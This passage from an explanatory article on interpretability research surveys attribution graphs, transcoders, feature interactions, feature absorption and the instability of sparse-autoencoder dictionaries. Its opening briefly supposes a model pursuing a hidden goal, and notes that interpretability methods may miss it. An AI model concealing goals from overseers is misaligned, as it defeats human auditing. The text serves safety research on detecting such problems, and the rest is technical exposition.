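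A graph might happen to reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden goal. But according to Lindsey and colleagues, if their method finds nothing wrong, that is only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance the method missed a problem.

### Why one graph is not an algorithm

The account of modular addition covers all 12,769 questions the network can receive, while the Dallas graph covers one prompt. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the feature activations, attention weights and error terms, so the team had to compute a second graph. The two graphs had the same structure, but neither shows which other cities or questions would produce it.

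Ameisen and colleagues write that the goal of circuit research is to find interpretable units whose connections hold on every input, but that their own graphs are only "locally valid". They compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near a single point, which becomes less accurate farther from that point.

A graph normally also leaves out inactive features, even if the reason they are inactive is what matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about a person it recognises, other features suppress the "can't answer" features, and it answers. The suppressed features then don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but they first had to suspect that something was being suppressed.

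Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also leaves out what determines them. In the acronym example, the word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Kamath and colleagues' later method can explain some of what is missing, but its results also apply to one prompt at a time.

The supernodes make it harder to compare prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them. They found none, and features tended to become more specific as the CLT got larger. A researcher can put whichever features are active for each prompt into a supernode called "say during", but the name then covers different features in different graphs. Two graphs can also show the same mechanism without sharing any features,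 so Lindsey and colleagues treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

### Grouping features automatically

Researchers can now compute graphs like these for models other than Anthropic's with an open-source program called circuit-tracer, and view them on a website called Neuronpedia. Training the CLT takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. For 5 million features and 9 billion parameters, they estimated about 3,800 hours.

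*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library that covers the whole process, from training a CLT to exploring the graphs. The team used it to train a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The library still holds attention fixed.

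Even with faster tools, researchers still have to label and group the features. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) do this with a fixed set of rules. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes a few short sentences about them, called probe prompts. Their program records which words in these sentences activate each feature most strongly and uses the pattern to assign the feature a role, such as detecting a particular word or promoting an upcoming one. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

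One feature is most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the probe prompts, it is most active on various small words, such as "the" and "as", when they come just before "capital". Its label under the rules is therefore "say capital", though from the Dallas prompt alone it could be a detector for "is".

Birardi and Paulo tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. In the Dallas graph, their rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A public version of the same graph, labelled by people, has 21 features in five supernodes.

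To compare the automatic supernodes with the human ones, the researchers tried to change the answers to prompts about the other 49 states to Austin. On each prompt, they suppressed the features for that state and activated those from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the human ones. In both cases, they used the automatic method to find the features to suppress, because people had labelled only the Dallas graph.

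The researchers then applied the same rules to other two-step questions. As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features in each layer.

| Question | Swaps tried | Successful with labelled features | Successful with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
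| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the artist who painted a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels. Only 4.2% of the swaps between states and 4.4% of those between books succeeded, so the labels carry information that influence alone does not. But the results vary widely between subjects, and because the other three have no human labels, it is unclear whether the rules, the graphs or the CLT caused the failures.

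The success rates do not measure how often the model reasons in two steps. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each swap, at several strengths, and counted the swap as a success if any attempt worked. Some combinations included features for the answer itself. Activating "say Austin" may well make the model say "Austin", whether or not it normally infers Texas first. The researchers do not claim to have fully identified the variables the model uses.

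In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely led to the intended new answer. So if inhibiting a supernode makes an answer less likely, that alone is weak evidence that the supernode's label is right.

### Other languages and images

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for features that appear in graphs across languages. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_l$ of its active text sequences that were in each language $l$, and from this a score:

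$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five languages, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 0 if it is active in only one.

In each of these models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the end. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English, so it doesn't depend on the model using English as a common internal language. It did not appear in smaller, four-layer models. The attribution graphs also had groups of multilingual features in the middle layers, though circuits for small grammatical words such as "the" stayed mostly language-specific. Changing a small set of features in the last layers could suppress one language in the output and substitute another.

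These results cover more inputs than the Dallas graph, but they mainly concern where shared features occur. A model can use the same feature for two languages and still connect it differently in each to what comes before and after it.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. They gave it pictures of Mars and Earth with the text "This is the planet" and made a graph for each. When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from the Earth graph, the later features and the answer changed to match Earth. When the model was given a picture of the sum 1 + 2, visual features for the numeral 3 were active in its middle layers, so it may do part of the calculation with visual features. They note that it is hard to distinguish features that carry out such a calculation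 from features that represent its result.

They grouped the features by hand and did not measure how often the method succeeds. They also ran their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the switch from Mars to Earth shows that the graph describes that version well, but the original model may work differently.

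## When the effects of features do not add up

Researchers usually test an attribution graph by changing one group of features at a time. Suppose that suppressing one group lowers an answer's score by 2 and suppressing another lowers it by 1. If suppressing both lowers it by 3, the effects add. If effects always added, a researcher could measure the effect of suppressing each of 16 features separately and predict the result of suppressing any of their 65,536 combinations.

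An interaction between features is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Dictionary features can interact even though an SAE's decoder adds them, because later layers apply nonlinear steps to the sum, such as the thresholds in MLPs and the products of query and key features in attention.

### The two-feature case

Let $g(S)$ be the output when a researcher keeps the features in the set $S$ and removes the others. For two features, the interaction is

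$$I = g(\{1,2\}) - g(\{1\}) - g(\{2\}) + g(\varnothing)$$

If the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise (AND), $I = 1$. If the output is 1 when at least one feature is present (OR), $I = -1$. If the output is 1 when exactly one feature is present (exclusive or, XOR), $I = -2$.

We can see how much an interaction matters by comparing the outputs with those of the best additive model, which is a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature kept. The best model is the one with the smallest average squared error over the four combinations.

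| Features kept | AND | Best additive prediction | XOR | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only feature 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only feature 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

For AND, the outputs have an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. Every prediction is off by 1/4, so the average squared error is 1/16. The share of the variance left unexplained is therefore

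$$\frac{1/16}{3/16} = \frac13$$

For XOR, each feature raises the output if the other is absent and lowers it if the other is present. These effects cancel on average, so the best additive model predicts 1/2 for every input. Its mean squared error is 1/4, which equals the variance of the output, so the model explains none of that variance.

OR also leaves 1/3 unexplained, but the sign of the interaction distinguishes the two delivery-fee programs. The interaction is +£5 if either condition earns free delivery and −£5 if both are required.

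The best additive model takes all four combinations into account, so a researcher who only removes features one at a time will do worse. For AND, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so adding the two effects predicts −1 when both are gone, but the true output is 0. For OR, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so the researcher might conclude that neither matters.

Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small behave much like the OR case. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Certain heads copy the name, and backup heads take over when those heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing 11 such heads one at a time lowers the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.67, but removing all 11 together lowers it by 1.30. For 11 random heads, the separate effects add up to roughly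 the effect of removing them together.

### Sixteen features at a time

Ma, Mei and Sala applied the same idea to dictionary features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they chose one layer and one token position and took the 16 features with the highest activations there. They then subtracted the contributions of some of these features from the activation vector and ran the rest of the forward pass. They left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the autoencoder's error, so keeping all 16 features gives the model's original output.

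They tried 384 random subsets per prompt, with each feature having an even chance of staying in. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the subsets and tested its predictions on the other 128. Their measure, the additivity residual, is the share of variance that the additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{average of } \big(g(S) - a(S)\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}, \qquad a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

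The output $g$ was a score or a difference between two scores, such as the right verb form's score minus the wrong one's. They studied six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, working out who receives something (as with Anna and Tom), and comparing numbers. Testing each in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 settings.

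The median residual ranged from about 0.015 to 0.082, so the additive model typically explained more than 90% of the variance. In all three models, the residual was higher for factual recall than for name copying or verb agreement. Replacing the output with one that depends linearly on the activation vector reduced the residual to zero, apart from rounding error, as expected.

Some of this additivity might not come from the dictionary, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. Ma and colleagues therefore rotated the coordinates, replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures that cover the same directions and have the same total. The features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but the gap varied a lot. For verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. For comparing numbers in the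 same model, the two were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.066. Dictionary features are therefore usually better units than random mixtures for predicting joint effects, though random mixtures are a weak baseline.

The team then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. They scored each model by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The pair terms raised the average score from 0.9782 to 0.9959 and improved it in every setting. Replacing them with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms gave worse results in every setting, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having more numbers to adjust.

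The change looks small because the additive model already ordered the subsets well. It matters more when picking the subset with the highest output. On average, the additive model's pick fell short of the best subset by 2.7% of the range between the best and worst subsets, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model's pick.

An autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have features whose effects add better. In a comparison on three behaviours of six autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether a subset of features would raise or lower the output. The additivity residual did correlate with these mistakes (0.27 to 0.43), which is partly expected because both measure how well the same additive model predicts.

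### How much depends on the setting

The 18 settings all use fairly late layers, where less of the computation remains. Residuals were usually higher in earlier layers. For name copying in GPT-2 Small, the median fell from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. For comparing numbers in Llama, it fell from 0.32 at layer 8, about the same as for a pure AND, to 0.056 at layer 21. The random mixtures showed a similar decline, so part of the decline comes from the shorter remaining computation, not from better features. In Llama, however, the residual for name copying was higher at layer 27 than at layer 8.

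The residual also depends on which subsets the researcher samples. If each feature stays in with probability $p$, an AND of two features has a residual of

$$\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

This is 1/3 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.9, because both features are usually present, so the output seldom changes in a way that reveals the interaction. Ma and colleagues tried $p = 0.75$ in nine settings, and pair terms still improved the ordering in all nine. When they removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of the nine. A dictionary can therefore look nearly additive when a researcher changes features slightly, and less additive when the researcher removes them completely.

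Interactions were much larger in a test of steering. The team took 16 published feature directions, each from a different layer, meant to improve Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. They tried 1,024 combinations and recorded Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions for each. They used half the combinations to fit the models and the other half to test them.

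| Test | Model | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 main settings | Additive | 0.015 to 0.082 (medians) | 0.9782 (average) |
| | With pairs | not compared here | 0.9959 (average) |
| MMLU-Pro steering | Additive | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| | With pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Here the additive model explained only about 36% of the variance. If the 16 directions were tested separately and the best ones combined, the combination could easily do worse than the separate results suggest.

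Factors other than the difficulty of the questions may contribute to this. The steering test adds directions instead of removing active features, and a change in one layer can alter how the model responds to changes in later ones. The tests also measure different kinds of output. A score can move gradually, but an answer counts only as right or wrong, so two small pushes may have no effect separately and change the answer together. We can't tell how much each factor contributes without a test that varies them one at a time.

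Adding pair terms lowered rank fidelity in four of the 14 subjects. It fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law, for example, but rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the results for single subjects are noisy. Still, a pairwise model has 137 coefficients to estimate, so it can fit chance patterns in the sample.

### What a pair term does not explain

A pair term shows that the combined effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't show why. The features might together push a neuron past its threshold, raise the same attention score, or supply the same information to later layers so that either is enough. Each cause needs a different account of the algorithm, even if the fitted coefficients are equal.

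The coefficient is also an average over the other 14 features. Suppose features 1 and 2 reinforce each other when feature 3 is present and weaken each other by the same amount when it is absent. Their average interaction is zero, so the pairwise model misses the effect even though it has a term for that pair. Only a term for all three features would capture it.

The main tests cover one layer at a time, so they don't measure how a feature in layer 8 interacts with one in layer 21. They leave out inactive features and hold the less active ones fixed. The 16 features tested are the most active, which may not be the ones that affect the output most. The residual tends to grow with the number of features. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. A low residual for 16 features is therefore weak evidence that the residual would be low for several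 hundred.

Finally, the team fits a separate model for each prompt, so a pair term, like an edge in an attribution graph, may not apply to other text.

### When the set of features changes

The additivity tests hold the text fixed and remove features that the text activates. Combining properties in the text raises another problem, because the added property may change which features are active. For example, "yellow shovel" may not keep all the features that "shovel" activates and add some for "yellow", as we might expect.

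Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time. At each step, they checked which of the features originally active on the noun were still active there. They used models from four families, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features. The share grew with the number of adjectives and was usually larger in later layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the features. So many of the feature effects measured for "shovel" may not apply to "yellow shovel", even if effects add perfectly on each prompt.

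Some losses are harmless. For example, a feature for nouns that come directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes in between. This may be one reason why the first adjective usually caused the largest drop. Some autoencoders also allow only a fixed number of active features per token, so every new feature has to displace an old one.

To check that autoencoders can preserve a set of features, Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known directions. They compared the features active for the sum of two directions with the features active for either direction alone. When the autoencoder was large enough, the two sets nearly matched, with overlap scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. But the artificial activations are sums by construction, and no network computes anything with them. The instability in real models could come from the autoencoder, the network or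 both.

The team looked for explanations in several ways:

- **Earlier use.** They applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, so the model may already have used some of that information.
- **Suppression.** For most of those earlier-active features in the same model, the autoencoder's reading at the noun was close to zero and not strongly negative. This suggests that they faded and that nothing actively opposed them. In Mistral-7B, however, nearly all the readings were negative.
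- **Interference.** Adding random mixtures of feature directions could switch off a similar share of features in some layers. In the Gemma models, this happened mainly in early and middle layers, which doesn't fit the greater losses in later layers with real adjectives.

They also considered whether a more specific feature activates in place of a general one, but autoencoders designed to reduce this problem showed broadly the same pattern. The section "Whether dictionary features are the variables the network computes with" discusses such faults in the dictionary further.

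This experiment counts features without measuring how much they affect the network's behaviour. A barely active feature that drops to zero counts as much as a strongly active one, and the lost features may have had little influence on the output. The experiment also covers only adjectives and nouns. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a list of active features as a list of independent properties.

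### Product terms in the decoder

If features don't combine by simple addition, one response is to change the dictionary. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues do this in *PolySAE*. They keep the usual encoder but add products of feature activations to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + (\text{products of three features})$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction that appears only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The paper's example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, but that feature doesn't show any connection to "star" or "coffee". It can instead add the features for "star" and "coffee", but the sum doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. PolySAE can add a further direction to that sum for the combination.

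A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. The autoencoder for GPT-2 Small instead forms 64 weighted sums of the feature activations and squares them. Since $(z_1 + z_2)^2 = z_1^2 + 2z_1z_2 + z_2^2$, the squares contain the products of pairs of activations. All pairs share these 64 sums, so the autoencoder needs only about 3% more parameters.

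These products describe a different kind of interaction from the one Ma and colleagues measured. Suppose an activation vector is exactly $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$. The decoder needs no product term, but the neuron responds only when both features are present, if each activation is 0 or 1. Now suppose an earlier layer has detected the combination and added $z_1 z_2 d_3$ to the vector, and later layers only read $d_3$ linearly. The decoder then needs a product term, or a third feature, although the later computation contains no interaction.

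Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs on one layer of each of four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. To test how well single features capture concepts, they used the best feature to classify texts by properties such as language, profession and topic. The average F1 score, which combines the share of relevant texts a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are relevant, was about 8 points higher than with ordinary SAEs. The gain was 12 points in some cases and less than 1 in another.

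Reconstruction error was higher with the product terms in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and, to the precision reported, equal in two. If products of features made up much of what ordinary SAEs fail to reconstruct, we might expect the product terms to reduce the error. The better classification scores suggest instead that these terms changed which features the autoencoder learned.

The learned interactions seem to reflect more than how often features occur together. Their strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with the number of times both features were active, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary covariance between SAE features. GPT-4o-mini also rated 70,000 pairs by how well the interaction matched the concept that the two features would suggest, and gave 8,550 of them (12%) a score above 0.9. Many combinations are therefore apparently meaningful, but they are a minority, and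 the judgement comes from one language model.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts, with 12 prompts for each. Raising "Canada" and "oil", for example, made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline when asked about a controversial cross-border project. Steering with PolySAE directions moved the intended word up the model's ranking of next tokens in 230 of 324 cases. For 21 of the 27 concepts, PolySAE directions did better on average than those from an ordinary SAE.

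However, the steering vector was $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two features' ordinary directions, without the product term. The experiment is evidence that PolySAE learns useful single-feature directions. To find out whether the model uses the product direction $b_{ij}$, researchers would have to add or remove that direction while holding the two single-feature contributions fixed.

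## Whether dictionary features are the variables the network computes with

We can describe the online shop's customers with two variables, basket size and membership, or with four combined features, such as "member with a large basket" and "non-member with a small basket". The combined description is sparser, because each customer has exactly one active feature, and it loses no information. But it turns the rule that a large basket or membership earns free delivery into a list of four fees. With nine kinds of basket and nine kinds of customer, the list would have 81 entries. Someone could use it to predict every fee without noticing that the program checks basket size and membership separately.

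A feature dictionary can have the same fault even if it reconstructs every activation well.

### What one layer's activations leave open

The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of a layer's activations, while features of the model give the simplest graph of the network's whole computation, with the fewest connections. SAEs are trained to find features of the activations, but explaining an algorithm requires features of the model.

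Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn the two colours and two shapes, with two features active for each object, or it could learn the four combinations, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the four combinations, although the network uses colour and shape separately.

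Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested a case like this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their inputs contained one feature from each of two pairs, and a small network stored all four features in two dimensions. The SAEs with the lowest loss learned combinations of features, whatever the learning rate and penalty, because a combination needs less total activation. If two perpendicular features each have strength 1, their activations add up to 2, but a single dictionary feature that points halfway between them produces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Even when three quarters of the inputs contained just one feature, the SAEs did not reliably find the true features.

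The preference can reverse when more features are active. In the discussion below the Apollo Research post, one of its authors considers two groups of nine elements with about three active in each. A dictionary could have 18 separate features or 81 combined ones, one for each pair of elements from different groups. If a combined feature is active whenever both its elements are, the numbers of active features are:

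| Active elements in each group | Active features, separate | Active features, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

With three active elements in each group, a well-tuned SAE should learn the 18 separate features. But the next layer may still compute with the 81 combinations, for instance because it responds differently to each pair. An explanation using the 18 features would then need an extra rule for every pair that matters. If the next layer processes the two groups separately, the 18 features are the right variables. The activations are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only activations cannot distinguish them.

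The post's other examples have the same cause. Suppose ten neurons approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives $x^2$. That sum is one direction in a ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from other directions. A reader who reproduced the example recovered the direction from gradients, which depend on what happens downstream. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied is a trained example. It computes with ten directions in a space of 512 neurons, which the team identified from the weights that lead to the output.

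Activations can also contain patterns that the network never uses. If two inputs $x$ and $y$ are always related in the data but the network treats them as independent, a dictionary may still include features for their relationship.

### Splitting and absorption

A single feature in a small dictionary may become several in a larger one, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma-2-2B that responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responded to tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to find. But splitting makes an account of the algorithm longer, because one connection becomes two and someone has to notice that both serve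 the same function.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The obvious dictionary has a feature for each, and both are active on "short". An SAE can lower the total activation by including some of the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature's direction and switching the "starts with S" feature off for that word. The reconstruction is still perfect. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the total activation falls from 2 to 1.41, as in the toy model above.

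Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data made from four known features. When the features were active independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature (the specific one) could be active only when another (the general one) was active. The SAE's unit for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the unit for the specific feature was the sum of the two features' directions.

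The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. One dictionary feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that do, but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

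To check that this affected the model's output, the team asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the score for "S". When they first took the "starts with S" component out of that feature's direction, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

This leaves a gap in any circuit built from the dictionary. The rule "if the 'starts with S' feature is active, answer S" fails for "short", although the network may handle "short" like any other word. An attribution graph for "short" would show an edge from the word to the answer, as if the model had memorised its first letter. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". This edge could arise in a similar way if the Dallas feature's direction includes part of "Texas", but it could also be a real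 shortcut in the model.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the information about the first letter to another position.

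A Matryoshka SAE is meant to prevent absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first few hundred features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so must the first few thousand, and so on. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not, switching "starts with S" off on the word "short" makes the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

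*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design substantially reduced absorption and splitting in Gemma-2-2B, with competitive reconstruction. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a remaining "soft" form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but tends to activate more weakly when the specific feature activates more strongly. The general feature's value therefore still depends on which specific feature accompanies it, which matters when using it as a variable in a formula. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds that earlier hierarchical designs learn general and specific features without showing which specific features belong to which general ones.

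### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the network's own variables, we would expect different seeds to give the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

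Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Training for longer increased the overlap, but enlarging the dictionary reduced it. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, though its match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear meaning is therefore weak evidence that the network needs a feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

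SAEs with the ReLU activation and sparsity penalty described earlier were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier work using smaller ReLU dictionaries had found over 90% overlap in GPT-2.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors.

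Removing the stable features (those that appeared in at least 95% of runs) damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features (those that appeared in at most 5% of runs). The team removed more of the unstable features because they are active less often. The unstable features tended to detect word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often detected phrases or broader meanings.

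Together, the unstable features occupied a similar part of activation space in every run, and a classifier trained to recognise their directions in one run worked about equally well in another, so they were not just noise. Two runs can therefore cover the same region with features that point in different directions. If a circuit passes through such a region, researchers using different seeds would draw different nodes and edges for the same computation.

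Gerasimov and colleagues also made a more consistent dictionary by pooling features from several runs, keeping those most likely to recur and training the result briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But features that recur can still be the wrong variables, because every run uses the same objective and data. In one test by Anders and colleagues, for example, all five SAEs learned combined features.

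Similar performance is not a sign of similar features, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states. The Apollo Research team reports that the features an SAE finds also depend heavily on its training text, although the network's own variables should stay the same whatever text researchers use to study them.

### What the dictionary misses

The network seems to use what an SAE's reconstruction error contains, since Marks and colleagues severely disrupted their model by removing the error terms. The error therefore matters more than it would if it were random noise.

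The error may also have structure that a dictionary of directions cannot capture. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that not all SAE error is linearly decomposable. Adding more directions might never remove the part that isn't, and some of the missing variables might be something other than directions. The section "Procedures recovered in language models: addition, counting and rhyme" describes variables that lie along curves.

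### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can use a randomly initialised network as a control because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In a January 2026 revision, they report that the SAEs often score similarly on both.

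In one of their measures, a language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it. It then receives texts with certain words marked and judges from the description whether those words activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, the team gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that the input had no consistent meaning. The scores then fell to near chance.

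A possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is rare. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ contains a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random layer can output the same sparse set of features it receives, along new directions, so it can pass on the structure of its input without computing anything of interest. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear steps can make their input appear sparser, but they don't establish which effect explains their results.

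The features from random networks differed in one way that the standard scores do not reflect. They usually responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing. The gap between trained and random networks was also larger in small models, and earlier work on networks trained on chess found that SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones.

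*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the dictionary instead of the network. Freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values made reconstruction only modestly worse by two measures of how it affects the model's predictions. When classifiers could use five features to detect a concept, the partly frozen SAEs scored 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones.

These controls undermine the usual evidence that a dictionary is good, but they don't show that its features are wrong. Measures of how features connect may be more informative. For example, Farnik and colleagues found that these connections were much less sparse in a randomised transformer than in a trained one.

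### New combinations of familiar features

A variable in an algorithm should keep its meaning when it appears in an unfamiliar combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether SAE features do. They made artificial activations by mixing known features into a space with fewer dimensions than features, and left certain combinations out of the training data. For instance, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. An SAE unit meant to detect feature 1 could then partly track feature 2 without the mistake showing up in training, but it would show up when features 1 and 3 appeared together.

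An SAE can fail this test because its dictionary may contain the wrong directions or its encoder may incorrectly identify which of them are active. The encoder applies the same formula to every input, and that formula is learned from the combinations in the training data. Older methods instead search for the best sparse combination separately for each input. One such method, FISTA, starts from zero and improves its answer in many small steps.

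Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two causes by changing one part at a time:

- **FISTA with the true dictionary** identified the active features well enough for a classifier to be about 97% accurate on new combinations, with up to 10,000 features.
- **FISTA with the SAE's dictionary** recovered the features hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder did.
- **FISTA with a dictionary learned by an older method** supported 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a classifier applied directly to the activations. This held for up to 500 features. With more features, the learned dictionary became much less accurate.

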